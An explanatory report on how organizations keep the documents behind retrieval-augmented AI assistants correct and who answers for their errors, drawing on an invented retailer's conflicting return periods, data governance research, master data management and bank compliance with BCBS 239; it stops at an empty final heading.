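# Maintaining authoritative sources for AI systems, and who answers for their errors

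## What is an authoritative source for an AI system?

An authoritative source is the one an organization has designated to prevail on a given matter. For example, a land registry settles who owns a house, and a shop's returns policy settles how long a customer has to return a purchase. Offices relied on such sources long before they had computers, but the subject has become more pressing because companies, universities and government agencies now run AI assistants that answer questions from documents the organization supplies. An AI system's *corpus* is the collection of documents or records it has to answer from. When something in the corpus is wrong or out of date, the assistant can repeat the mistake to everyone who asks, and they never see the faded cover or the old date in the footer that might have made a human reader suspicious.

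### A shop with two return periods

An invented retailer has for years let customers return goods within 60 days. Its policy author, a manager in the legal department, cuts the period to 30 days for everything sold from 1 March. On the morning of 1 March, the content team, which looks after the website, updates the returns page. An old PDF handbook for store staff still has the 60-day rule, and nobody edits it or takes it down. The retailer's AI team has set up a customer assistant on software from an outside supplier, and the assistant draws on both the returns page and the handbook.

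A customer buys a kettle on 10 March. On 20 April, 41 days later, she asks the assistant whether she can still return it. The correct answer is no, because her last day to return it was 9 April, but the handbook's rule would give her until 9 May.

### How a document becomes an answer

A language model cannot answer her unaided, because its training text may never have included this shop's rules, or may have included last year's. *Data Quality Challenges in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Müller, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) gives this gap as the main reason firms connect models to their own documents, because without company data the answers tend to be generic or inaccurate. Universities want the same thing. *Knowledge Management for Safer AI*, an article from EDUCAUSE, the American association for information technology in higher education, says that enterprise AI tools need to "know"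 the universities that use them.

The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The system looks up passages in a corpus and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write the answer. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which attached a model to a copy of Wikipedia. The form common today has four steps.

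The builders first collect text from wherever the organization keeps it, such as websites, shared drives and databases. The retailer's handbook gets in at this step, perhaps because the AI team pointed the software at a whole folder.

The software next cuts each document into passages called chunks, because a model can process only so much text at once. Lewis and colleagues, for example, cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software stores these vectors in a database called the *index*, a searchable copy of the corpus that the system consults instead of the original documents. Editing an original doesn't change the index until the software processes that document again, and practitioners told Müller and colleagues that old text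 can remain in the database after the source has changed.

When the customer asks her question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the software fetches the chunks whose vectors are most similar. Weber (2026) points out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that the language model plays no part in this. The search measures similarity of meaning, so a passage about a 60-day return period matches a question about returns about as well as a passage about a 30-day one.

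Last, the system puts the fetched chunks into the prompt, along with the question and some standing instructions, and the model writes the answer. The system can also show the chunks so that a reader can check the answer against them.

Weber also describes a newer variant, *agentic RAG*, in which the model decides what to look for and calls web search, enterprise search or database queries as tools. Developers use it for large collections that change often, such as intranets and company websites. The corpus is then whatever the tools can reach. The retailer's handbook could become a source because someone left it on a drive that the search tool covers, even if nobody chose it as one.

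### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the corpus

A model stores what it learns in training in its *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. No line in the weights contains the return period, so an editor cannot open the weights and correct it. Retraining the whole model to fix individual facts is far too expensive. Researchers have therefore tried *model editing*, which changes a small subset of the weights to replace one fact and leave everything else alone.

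Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine such methods by checking whether edited models handle negation. In one example, an edit changes the model's answer about the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English. When asked to complete the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the model still produces "English", because the edit has tied her name to a word without teaching the model a fact. On one standard test set, edited versions of Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to the plain question 96 to 98% of the time, depending on the method, and to the negated question 67 to 77% of the time.

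Liu and colleagues write that every method collapses on all four of their test sets, which slightly overstates their results. On one set, the Llama model gave the edited answer to the negated question only 4 to 8% of the time. But on the same set, when the edit itself was a negation ("is not English"), the model gave the excluded answer 34 to 56% of the time. The study tested two small models from 2024, and better methods may come. Even so, a company that rents its model usually cannot change its weights.

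A corpus is much easier to change than a trained model. Lewis and colleagues built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then listed 82 national leadership positions that had changed hands between those dates. Without retraining the model, they asked it questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" using each index. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%.

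The experiment is usually, and rightly, presented as good news, but it also shows how completely a stale index can make a model's answers stale. With the old index, the model scored 4% on questions about current leaders. Whoever maintains the documents therefore largely controls the answers. Lewis and colleagues warned that Wikipedia, or any other source the model might use, will probably never be entirely factual.

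### Authority is one thing and truth another

A source becomes authoritative when somebody designates it as such. According to NIST's *Authoritative Source*, a glossary entry on identity checking from the US standards agency, such a source should have access to accurate information, or verified copies of it, but agencies often settle which sources qualify by "a policy decision". Under the US Department of Energy's *Authoritative Data Source*, also a definition for identity data, when two systems disagree, the information in the authoritative one is "considered to be the most accurate". This is a sensible way to resolve conflicts between databases, but the entry it favors may still be wrong.

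*Ground truth* means what is actually correct, but people who test AI systems also use the term for the reference answer they score the system against. In the Darrieux example, the testers used "English" as the ground truth, although her mother language was French. The same thing could happen at the retailer by accident if the test writers copied the expected answers from the handbook. An assistant that told customers "60 days" would then get full marks.

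A *system of record* is narrower than either. It is the database that an organization treats as authoritative for a particular item of data. The retailer's order system is the system of record for the date on which the customer bought her kettle, so if a store's sales report has a different date, the retailer uses the one in the order system. Where several systems hold the same customer's details, some firms reconcile the copies into one "golden record". Rules like the return period often have no system of record and are kept in web pages, PDFs and emails instead. The retailer has a problem partly because no database field holds its 30-day return period.

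A designated source can be wrong, as American death records show. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays US state pensions, uses its master file of Social Security numbers as its official source of death information. It posted about 5.6 million death records in 2025 and later found 12,504 of them, or 0.22%, to be erroneous, according to the SSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration's Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026). Some errors came from technicians who typed a wrong number, and others from false reports by relatives, banks or other agencies.

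An error rate of 0.22% is low, but each error is a disaster for the person concerned. In *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025), the Social Security Administration called its records highly accurate but conceded that benefits stop when it wrongly lists someone as dead, and that proving the mistake "will always seem too long and challenging". The agency also shares the data with other bodies. The Social Security Advisory Board says about 8,000 living people are recorded as dead each year, and lists closed bank accounts and refusals of credit or employment among the results. Until someone corrects the record, it overrides even the person appearing alive at the counter, which is about as strong as evidence gets.

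A source can also be right when hardly anyone treats it as the authority. In 1876 a whaling ship reported a sandy island in the Coral Sea, west of New Caledonia, and chart-makers copied it for decades. As Seton, Williams and colleagues (2013) recount, the French hydrographic service removed Sandy Island from its charts in 1974, and Australian soundings put the sea floor there at least 1,488 metres down. But the island remained in Google Maps and in a digital coastline data set, originally from a US mapping agency, that scientists around the world had adopted as their standard. Satellite data seemed to confirm the island because sea temperatures were missing at that spot, but they were missing because the processing had used the same faulty coastline to blank out land. In 2012 an Australian research ship sailed there and found open water, as the French charts had shown since 1974.

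### Three kinds of wrong answer

The retailer's assistant can go wrong at different points, and each calls for a different repair.

A *source error* is a wrong answer that accurately repeats a wrong or outdated document. It can occur even when the search and the writing both work as designed. For example, an assistant might find a handbook passage that gives the wrong return period and tell a customer, "Yes, you have 60 days from purchase, so you can return the kettle until 9 May."

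In a *retrieval error*, the system fetches the wrong passage or misses the right one, although the right one is in the corpus. Suppose a customer has changed her mind about a purchase and asks whether she can return it. The search brings back a passage on the two-year warranty for faulty goods, and the assistant answers, "Yes, you have two years to send it back." The warranty passage is correct but doesn't apply to her.

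A *generation error* is a wrong answer that the retrieved passages do not support. For example, the search finds the new returns page, and the model writes, "The limit is 30 days, but loyalty members get 45, so you can still return it." No passage mentions loyalty members. Models can add such claims because their weights still influence the answer when a corpus is attached. Sometimes the addition is right. On one set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer.

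An error can fit more than one label. When the assistant answers from the handbook, one could also blame the search for missing the correct returns page, which is in the corpus too. A practical test is whether correcting or removing a document would fix the answer. Correcting or removing the handbook would, so the 60-day answer is primarily a source error. The warranty document needs no correction, so in that case the search needs fixing.

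A corpus can also lack the answer even if every statement in it is true. The University of Wisconsin–Madison gave a pilot chatbot a large set of documents from its policy library so that employees could ask about topics such as sick leave. Didier Contis, the university's chief information officer, told EDUCAUSE that the documents lacked some essential context and that the university needed people who knew each policy to test the answers. If an assistant guesses to fill such a gap, it makes a generation error, but the fix is to write the missing document.

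Practitioners seem to have the most trouble with the documents themselves. In 16 interviews at two large IT service companies, Müller and colleagues coded 73 data-quality challenges at the collecting step, compared with 15 to 24 at each later step. These are counts of what people talked about, so they are weak evidence of how often each kind of error reaches a user.

### Who looks after a source, and who answers for it

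Data managers distinguish three roles, which the UK government's *Data Ownership in Government* defines. A *data owner* has dedicated ownership of a group of data, which in practice means the right to decide the content of a record or document and the duty to answer for it. A *data steward* does the day-to-day work that the owner's decisions require. A *custodian* captures, stores and disposes of data in line with the owner's requirements.

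At the retailer, the policy author owns the return rule and the content team is its steward, at least on the website. The AI team resembles a custodian, though imperfectly. It stores and moves text without deciding what the rule is, but by choosing which folders to index, it helps decide which version of the rule customers get.

It is unclear who the handbook's steward is. The UK government's *Data ownership model* (2026) describes the lack of a shared understanding of such roles as most acute for critical data on which several organizations may rely, and the handbook has the same problem on a smaller scale. Store staff use it, and now the assistant does too, but the content team may well consider it the stores' responsibility.

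*Lineage* is the record of where a piece of data came from, what changed it and where it went. Missing lineage is easy to overlook until something fails. The SSA Office of Inspector General randomly sampled people whom the agency had recorded as dead between 2020 and 2024 and later corrected to living. In 45% of the corrections, technicians had not documented why the death was recorded or why they removed it. The agency therefore cannot properly answer those people's questions or look for patterns that would prevent further errors. RAG makes lineage harder to keep. Müller and colleagues found that once text is converted to vectors in a database, stewards lose track of which documents feed which answers.

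*Accountability* is the duty to explain an error and correct it. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for an error or to stop it. Different people or companies may bear these duties. Suppose the customer relies on the 60-day answer and pays to post her kettle back, but the warehouse refuses it. The retailer may hold the policy author or the content team accountable, and they will have to find the handbook and withdraw it. Her legal claim, if she has one, will normally be against a company, most likely the retailer, which is the *deployer* because it put the assistant to use. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. Whether the *provider*, the company that supplied the software, owes anybody anything depends on the contract and local law.

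## What do decades of governing business records show?

Organizations appointed data owners and stewards long before they had AI assistants, because records in their ordinary databases conflicted. The sales and billing departments, for example, kept customer lists that didn't match. Companies and public bodies have worked on this problem for decades, and regulators have pushed the largest banks especially hard. There are now good methods for deciding which record should prevail, but organizations have had much less success getting everyone to use them.

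### Quality depends on the use

Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond Accuracy*, defined good data as data that are fit for use by the people who use them, because they thought accuracy alone was too narrow a standard. To find out what data users care about, they asked 25 data users in industry and 112 business students with work experience to list whatever came to mind, which produced 179 attributes. They then mailed a questionnaire to 1,500 business-school graduates, asking them to rate 118 attributes from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important), and got 355 usable replies. A statistical analysis reduced the attributes to 20 dimensions, and a card-sorting exercise with 30 more people left 15 dimensions in four categories.

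| Category | Dimensions | The retailer's old handbook after 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation | Staff believe it, but its return period is wrong for new sales |
| Contextual | Relevance, timeliness, completeness, amount of data, added value | Out of date for new sales, still right for older ones |
| Representational | Ease of understanding, interpretability, conciseness, consistent format | Clear and well organized |
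| Accessibility | Ease of access, security | Any member of staff can open it |

The new return rule covers only goods sold from 1 March, so a customer who bought a toaster on 28 February has until 29 April to bring it back. On 20 April, when the kettle buyer asks her question, the handbook's 60-day limit is wrong for her but still right for the toaster buyer. A useful label for the handbook would therefore have to specify which sales it applies to, not just whether it is good or bad.

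The people surveyed still rated "accurate" and "correct" as the two most important single attributes. After Wang and Strong grouped related attributes, believability ranked first with an average of 2.71 (lower is more important), and accuracy ranked fourth with 3.05. The exact order means little because the averages are close and three-quarters of the graduates never replied.

Wang and Strong dropped traceability, or how easily a user can trace and verify data, after card sorters could not agree on a category for it. It had ranked eleventh of the 20 dimensions. Perhaps people care where a figure came from mainly after it has turned out to be wrong.

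### Who gets to decide

Somebody has to judge whether data are fit for use. *Data Governance as a Collective Action Problem* (Benfeldt, Persson and Madsen, 2020) defines *data governance* as the principles that settle who holds the decision rights over an organization's data, meaning the authority to make particular kinds of choices, and who answers for them. For example, governance might give the head of customer service the right to set the standard for addresses. Setting that standard, checking addresses against it and fixing the bad ones is management.

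The choices fall into five broad areas. Somebody must decide what the organization wants its data for, how good the data have to be, how to describe them so that others can interpret them (a return rule needs a "valid from" date, for example), who gets access, and when to create, keep and retire the data. People at different levels can make these decisions, so a few executives might settle the purposes for the whole company while managers in each unit set the quality standards.

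The retailer has gaps in this scheme. Its policy author clearly had the right to change the rule, but it is unclear who, if anyone, has the right to retire the handbook. The AI team probably did not realize it was making a decision about access when it pointed the software at a whole folder.

"Customer data" is also too broad a category for one person to own effectively. A trade article on retail banking, *Binding the Governance Organization to the Data*, advises companies to split such data into attributes and make exactly one party accountable for each. That party can delegate the daily work to several others.

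### How a golden record is built

Wang and Strong mention a large manufacturer that could not combine its sales to a single customer because it had given that customer many different customer numbers. The usual fix is to reconcile the duplicate records into a golden record in two steps, matching and survivorship.

Matching software identifies which records describe the same person. It standardizes the entries, so that "St." and "Street" are treated as the same, and then estimates how strongly each field supports a match. Suppose two records of the same person show the same date of birth 95% of the time, while records of two different people share one about once in 20,000 times. A shared date of birth then multiplies the odds of a match by 19,000 (0.95 divided by 1/20,000).

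Even a shared date of birth and surname may not be enough to show that two records belong to the same person. In a list of a million customers, the odds that a randomly chosen record belongs to one particular person start at about one in a million. A shared date of birth raises them only to about 1 in 50. If a shared surname multiplies them by another 1,000, they reach 19 to 1, and one merger in 20 would still combine records of two different people. The real error rate would be higher, because twins share both. Firms therefore often set two thresholds. The software merges pairs that score above the upper one, keeps pairs below the lower one separate, and sends the rest to a data steward.

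*Survivorship rules* then determine which value goes into the golden record. Common rules take the most recent value, the most complete one, or the one from the most trusted system. Suppose the retailer has three addresses for the kettle buyer.

| System | Address | Last change |
|---|---|---|
| Order system | 3 Mill Lane | 10 March, when she ordered the kettle |
| Billing system | 8 Harbour Street | Last November, after a check against her bank card |
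| Loyalty program | Flat 5, 22 Station Road, with postcode | Four years ago, when she joined |

Choosing the most recent address gives Mill Lane, choosing the most complete gives Station Road, and trusting the billing system most gives Harbour Street. All three rules are reasonable. If the customer moved to Harbour Street in November and had the kettle delivered to her mother in Mill Lane, the billing system has the right home address. But if she moved to Mill Lane on 1 March and has not yet told her bank, the most recent address is right. The three records would look exactly the same in both cases.

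No rule can tell these two cases apart, because the data is the same in both. Choosing a rule means guessing which kind of mistake is more common, and someone who knows how the addresses got into each system should make that guess.

Choosing each part of an address by a different rule can make things worse. Software that takes the newest street and the most complete postcode will produce Mill Lane with Station Road's postcode, an address that does not exist. If the kettle did go to her mother, the proper repair is to define home address and delivery address as separate fields, and a person has to make that decision.

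The firm must also choose where to keep the result. It can copy the golden record back into every system, keep one central version for the others to consult, or leave the records where they are and store only the links between them. Vilminko-Heikkinen, in *Establishing a MDM function*, a study of master data management (MDM) in a municipality, treats this as a choice that should depend on business needs and existing systems. The City of Helsinki's *Master data management* requires units that need master data to use it directly from the source and make no additional copies. The index behind the retailer's assistant is an additional copy, so it would have broken this rule as soon as the AI team built it.

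### Registers with legal force

A company's golden record binds only the company, but some public registers are authoritative by law. The Dutch system of key registers, for example, includes registers of people, businesses, addresses and land. A Dutch public body that needs somebody's address must generally use the one in the population register.

Officials must also report reasonable doubts about an entry to the body that keeps the register, which for residents is the municipality. The municipality investigates and can mark the entry as under investigation to warn other users. Officials may depart from an entry they have reported. Without this duty to report, compulsory use would be dangerous, because one wrong address would reach every agency and none of them would have to do anything about it.

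The law can also determine which copy of a record counts as proof. Finns can look up their own property on Suomi.fi, the national portal for public services, but what they see there is not proof of ownership. For that they need an official extract or certificate from the Land Information System, even though the portal shows information from the same system.

A reporting duty works only if somebody can notice the error. A caseworker who finds another family living at the registered address knows something is wrong. At the retailer, the warehouse staff can notice errors too. They refuse the kettle and hear from an angry customer that the assistant promised her 60 days, but they have no duty to tell anybody.

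### Why nobody wants to be the owner

All these methods assume that somebody will accept the job of owner. In *Master data management and its organizational implementation*, Vilminko-Heikkinen and Pekkola followed a municipality for 32 months through two successive projects to manage its most important records, or master data, jointly. They observed the work, interviewed the people involved and kept a diary. They counted 15 challenges, eight of them specific to master data, such as who owned the data and how to define it. People also had trouble agreeing on the basic categories and how finely to divide them. A municipality could, for instance, treat pupils, patients and taxpayers as three kinds of record or as one.

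Vilminko-Heikkinen and Pekkola (2019), in *Changes in roles, responsibilities and ownership in organizing master data management*, traced how people's ideas of ownership changed over the 32 months, and found that ownership affected both the progress of the projects and how other roles developed. Vilminko-Heikkinen (2017), in *Data, Technology, and People*, concluded that organizations that treat master data as only a matter of technology will be disappointed.

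Vilminko-Heikkinen, Brous and Pekkola (2016), in *Paradoxes, Conflicts and Tensions in Establishing Master Data Management Function*, identified thirteen paradoxes in such work. Benfeldt and colleagues single out three. The organization needed to identify data owners, but people stayed committed to their own group's work. They recognized the need for governance but avoided the tasks involved. They also agreed that the organization needed a common vision of its master data, but each kept an individual view.

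These publications seem to rest largely on a single municipality, and Vilminko-Heikkinen and Pekkola themselves advise caution about generalizing from it.

Benfeldt and colleagues heard similar complaints from a wider group. In 2017 they held six sessions, 14 hours in all, with 34 people from 13 Danish municipalities. Some municipalities could not get at their own data because suppliers kept it on their own servers and charged a lot for access. Participants struggled to convince their managers that the work was worth paying for, and said that most projects depended on a few enthusiasts. When one IT department visited elderly-care staff to discuss a digital strategy, the staff thought the visit was about which computers and phones to buy. In social services, some professionals feared that other people would misread their data and use it to overrule their judgment.

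Benfeldt and colleagues call this a *collective action problem*, in which people act in their own short-term interest and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a made-up example, five departments could each spend 10 hours a month keeping their records current, and each department's effort would save every department, itself included, 4 hours. If all five do it, each spends 10 hours and saves 20. But a department that stops gets its own 10 hours back and loses only 4, whatever the others do. So each has a reason to stop, but if all five do, none of them saves any time.

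If this is right, appointing an owner changes little unless the organization also changes what the owner gains or loses by doing the job. Benfeldt and colleagues suggest that departments should first make rules for their own data, and that a rule should move up a level only when it begins to affect other departments. They did not test this suggestion, though it sounds sensible. Their participants were mostly managers, consultants and technical staff trying to introduce data governance, so the study describes the departments that resisted it mainly through other people's complaints.

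### The banking test

Municipalities may simply lack money and outside pressure. The world's largest banks have more of both, and for more than a decade they have been required to put their data in order.

The orders came out of the financial crisis that began in 2007. Many banks could not add up their risks fully, quickly and accurately, or see where those risks were concentrated, according to *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) from the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervisors around the world. The document, known as BCBS 239, contains 11 principles for banks and three for supervisors. One asks a bank to strive for a single authoritative source for each type of risk, as summarized in AnalystPrep's study guide for finance exams, *Risk Data Aggregation and Reporting Principles*. The banks had three years to comply, according to Kutler's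 *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (2026).

In June 2022, more than six years after that deadline, national supervisors rated 31 of the world's most important banks on each principle, from 1 (not adopted) to 4 (fully complied with). According to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2023), two of the 31 complied fully with every principle, up from none in the previous report, in 2020. No principle was rated 4 at every bank.

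The figure of two banks in 31 makes the banks look worse than they were, because a single rating of 3, which calls for only minor work, is enough to fail. Most banks had a 3 or a 4 across the principles. Their slow progress is harder to excuse. The average rating rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, according to PwC figures that Kutler cites. With 31 banks and 11 principles there are 341 ratings, so the gain equals about ten ratings rising by one step. Average ratings for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports fell, and one bank dropped to the lowest possible rating for governance.

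Some of this may be an effect of measurement. Supervisors in several countries had begun to inspect more closely, and the pandemic exposed weaknesses they might otherwise have missed, so a bank could improve and still get a lower mark.

The Committee attributed the delays to old and fragmented IT systems, manual processes, and programs with too little money and board attention. Several banks still lacked complete data lineage and a common vocabulary for their data. Banks also tended to rate themselves higher than their supervisors rated them. Some considered themselves fully compliant, in a few cases since several assessments earlier, while they were running multi-year projects to fix systemic data problems.

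The pressure on banks was also limited. Some countries never made the principles binding, and supervisors mostly sent follow-up letters or required independent reviews. They very rarely demanded extra capital or restricted payments to shareholders, even when a bank had made little progress.

An anonymous bank in the 2023 report appointed data owners along the whole path from the first entry of a figure to the final report. Users who were unsure what a figure meant asked its owner, who also had to fix any faults. A committee under the bank's chief executive checked progress every month, and data management and monitoring improved. However, supervisors chose this case as an illustration, and the report has no figures for the improvement. The Committee also warned that good governance alone cannot overcome outdated systems.

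There are no newer ratings. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter based on meetings with supervisors and banks, describes the familiar obstacles of fragmented responsibilities, resistance to change, and too little attention from senior managers at certain banks. Data lineage remains difficult, partly because it keeps changing and takes a lot of work to maintain. The Committee says the use of AI in this field is still at an early stage, and that it makes good data management more important because AI output depends on good data. According to the European Central Bank's supervisory priorities for 2025 to 2027, quoted by Kutler, some banks "have still not addressed major shortcomings".

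Deloitte's *BCBS 239 Benchmark Survey 2026* (2026), which covered more than 50 mostly European banks, found that most now aim to trace figures from finished reports back to source systems. Many still lack systematic quality checks and detailed lineage for the spreadsheets and other tools that employees build themselves. A large majority could not say precisely what compliance had cost them. Deloitte sells advice on these matters and the banks were describing themselves, but neither has an obvious reason to invent those two gaps.

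### From records to documents

Finding owners will probably also be hard for the documents that AI systems read. If the retailer asks its departments to look after old PDFs, it is asking for the same unrewarded work as the Danish municipalities did, without a banking supervisor to back the request. As with the bankers' spreadsheets, people rely on the handbook every day, but no central inventory lists it.

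The retailer could still succeed where the banks failed, because its task is smaller. A global bank has to combine figures from subsidiaries in many countries, often on systems that were not designed to work together. The retailer may have a few hundred policy documents, which one determined person could read in a month or two. However, lineage is even harder to trace through an index of text chunks than through the banks' rows and columns of figures.

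This research is good evidence that ownership is hard to establish, but weak evidence of how much it helps. The researchers in the municipalities recorded what people did and said, and the banking supervisors rated each bank's arrangements. None of them counted the errors in a set of records before and after it got an owner, so their work doesn't show how many wrong answers better governance would prevent.

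The technical methods carry over less well than the lessons about people. In a database, each field has a defined meaning and software can compare one address with another, but a handbook has dozens of rules written in prose, some of them outdated, with exceptions scattered among them.

The retailer runs into this problem when it applies the survivorship rules to its two return periods. If someone in a store saved the handbook again on 5 March to correct a phone number, choosing the most recent document gives 60 days. Choosing the most complete one probably does too, because the handbook covers many cases that the web page leaves out. Only trusting the website gives the kettle buyer the right answer, and it gives the toaster buyer the wrong one unless the page also explains what happens to goods sold before 1 March.

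## What changes when a model reads the documents?

When only store staff read the retailer's handbook, its steward could correct it by replacing the file and telling people. Now the correction also has to reach the assistant's index. Two field studies examine how companies cope with this. One is based on interviews with people who build such systems for clients, and the other covers six large German companies.

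### How a steward loses sight of a passage

Suppose the handbook has 50 pages of about 400 words each, which makes 200 chunks of 100 words in the index. Three of them contain the 60-day rule, which appears in the chapters on returns and gift receipts and in a list of common questions. On 24 April, after the warehouse has refused the kettle, the content team deletes the old PDF and publishes a corrected one under a new file name. The software indexes the new file, but nobody has set it up to remove chunks from deleted files. The index now holds three chunks with the old rule, three with the new one and one from the returns page. If the search fetches five chunks for each question and these seven are the closest matches, at least one of the five will be out of date.

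The content team sees a folder of correct documents. To find the leftover chunks, someone on the team would have to know that the index exists, get access to a database that the AI team runs, and search it for a sentence they think they have deleted.

Tracing an answer back to its source is also hard. *AI data readiness*, an article from the consulting firm McKinsey, points out that one response may combine fragments of many documents, and that a correct document can still lead to a wrong answer if the system uses the wrong section. The corrected handbook might give the 30-day limit in one paragraph and keep 60 days for goods sold before 1 March in the next. If the software splits the text between the two paragraphs and the search retrieves only the first, the system tells the toaster buyer on 24 April that she is too late, although she has until 29 April.

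A search can also miss a passage when both the document and its copy are correct. Different embedding models turn the same sentence into different lists of numbers. If a company changes models without reprocessing its old chunks, questions and passages no longer match properly, and the search may miss the right passage. Müller and colleagues call this *embedding drift*.

Old text in storage does no harm if the search can't reach it. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a support assistant whose software regularly takes a new snapshot of the help articles and product documentation. A pointer limits the search to the latest snapshot, and the earlier ones stay in storage. This would keep the search from reaching the leftover chunks at the retailer. It would not have helped in March, because the old handbook was still in the folder and would have gone into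 every new snapshot.

Content teams often can't see how a model uses their documents, partly because of how companies divide the work. The software fetches particular chunks for each question and can log them. Engineers can read that log, but the content team usually doesn't receive it. Even a complete log shows only what the system gave the model, and the model may have ignored some of it.

### What the builders reported

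Müller and colleagues interviewed 16 people for an average of 45 minutes each: four data scientists, seven cloud architects, four consultants and a product manager. The interviewees came from only two employers, but they had built systems for clients in banking, car-making, chemicals, health care and other industries. The researchers stopped when further interviews no longer produced new points. One researcher coded the transcripts, and the team revised the codes in two workshops.

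The study's totals are confusing because they count different things. The abstract mentions 15 dimensions of data quality, but the body has 10, divided into 26 "challenges". Twelve of the 26 (46%) concern collecting the documents, four cutting and indexing them, six searching and four writing the answer. The researchers also coded individual points from the interviews. They assigned 73 of these to the collecting step, which is 54 to 57% of all the points. On either count, about half the problems builders described were in the documents before any AI had processed them.

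At the collecting step, interviewees described near-identical copies with small differences, documents scattered across systems, and collections in which one business unit's files outnumbered everyone else's. A consultant gave the example of a company that works with German contracts and then expands, whose assistant will give incomplete answers if the Middle Eastern contracts are missing. A data scientist said that a company has to define what counts as a new version before it can keep versions apart.

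Cutting documents into chunks and indexing them caused trouble with tables, images, and related information that ended up in different chunks. One architect said that full-page chunks have a drawback too, because models tend to concentrate on the beginning and end and can miss an answer in the middle.

At the search step, builders had to handle vague questions and decide how many chunks to fetch. Too few can leave out part of the answer, and too many can overload the model with irrelevant text. Outdated documents that nobody had flagged interfered with the results, and one architect called access control the trickiest part, because a search without proper access limits can leak confidential text. At the writing step, the complaints were about invented claims, low-quality sources, ignored formatting instructions, and answers that were too long or too short.

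Outdated documents appear under both collecting and searching, and poor sources also appear under writing. The division by step partly reflects where an interviewee happened to notice a problem. The interviewers also started from established quality dimensions, which researchers developed mostly for stored data, and this may have steered the conversation toward the collecting step. It is still plausible that the worst problems start there, because every later step depends on what the company collected, but the study did not measure how much damage each problem did.

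### Why accountability joined the list

Four of the five dimensions at the collecting step are Wang and Strong's earlier categories. Müller and colleagues added the fifth, accountability. It covers *ownership*, meaning who is responsible for a document, and *compliance*, which includes the rules on personal data and access. When responsibility is unclear, they write, companies leave gaps in oversight and take longer to step in.

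Müller and colleagues make the addition mainly because the traditional roles of owner, steward and custodian rely on somebody being able to watch the data in use. Indexing makes this impossible, so they conclude that traditional accountability mechanisms fail.

"Fail" seems too strong, because a log can restore much of what the steward has lost. The conclusion is also the researchers' own inference. They interviewed only technical staff, so no steward described what she could no longer see, and they quote nobody in the passage on ownership.

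Accountability may also have been missing from the older list because Wang and Strong surveyed people who use data, and a user wants a correct address whoever is responsible for it. A builder who finds two conflicting return periods has to find someone who can decide which is right. The need for an owner predates RAG, since Danish municipalities were already struggling with ownership in 2017. The index makes the owner's job harder and tracing more important. Traceability, which Wang and Strong dropped, is back in the newer list under searching.

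### What six German companies do

In *Data Governance Practices for Generative AI Powered Organizational Knowledge Management Systems*, Friedrich, Akbari and Fürstenau (2026) studied six knowledge management systems at companies in the DAX 40, an index of 40 major listed German companies. All six served employees. One helped support staff at a financial firm look up guidelines, and another answered personnel questions at a car company. Two had been in use for more than a year, and four were prototypes, tests or pilots. The researchers held seven interviews totaling just under six hours and read internal project documents and public technical documentation.

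They found 43 practices at individual companies and merged them into 17 practices in six groups. Nine of the 43 were only planned or under discussion, and the table has a separate count for these.

| Group | Practice | Companies using it | Only planned or discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | Catalogue of document stores, with contacts | 2 | 0 |
| | Central store for documents | 1 | 1 |
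| Checking content | Assigned responsibility for quality | 2 | 0 |
| | Manual checks | 5 | 0 |
| | Procedures to assess accuracy, such as metrics or a language model | 2 | 1 |
| | Templates for new documents | 2 | 1 |
| Adding context | Glossaries and data dictionaries | 0 | 1 |
| | New descriptive tags | 1 | 0 |
| Helping the search | Glossary of company abbreviations | 2 | 0 |
| | Trustworthiness score for each document | 1 | 1 |
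| | Hierarchical document structure | 0 | 1 |
| Deciding what may go in | Review and approval before inclusion | 3 | 0 |
| | Sensitivity classes | 1 | 1 |
| | Rules on which data are eligible | 2 | 0 |
| Protecting data | Automatic removal or masking of personal and sensitive data | 2 | 2 |
| | Access controls on the indexed chunks | 4 | 0 |
| | Logs of questions and answers | 4 | 0 |

Five companies had people check documents by hand, and two had assigned responsibility for the documents' quality. Only the financial firm with the support tool had done both. At the other four companies with manual checks, the study found nobody responsible for the documents' quality.

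These checks took place before publication or while a team was choosing documents for the system. If the retailer had checked its handbook in February, it would have passed, because 60 days was the rule then. The handbook became wrong on 1 March without anyone editing it. Only someone with ongoing responsibility for the handbook would have had a reason to look at it again.

The companies seem to have put more effort into protecting confidential information than into keeping the content correct. The eleven practices in the table's first four groups concern finding, checking and describing documents, and on average 1.6 of the six companies used each. The other six practices mostly concern sensitive information, and on average 2.7 companies used each. This is not very surprising, since a leak of personal data can lead to a fine, while an outdated handbook usually leads only to complaints.

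The carmaker with the personnel chatbot gave documents a trustworthiness score, which the system passes to the model along with the retrieved text. Of the six companies, it probably came closest to marking one source as more authoritative than another. Its documents were scattered across unmanaged stores because no earlier system had used them.

Templates were the only practice Friedrich and colleagues found that changed how people write documents. They found almost no training or awareness work, though they caution that companies often leave this until a system is fully deployed, and that the study's questions focused on practices with a direct effect.

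### What the companies gave up

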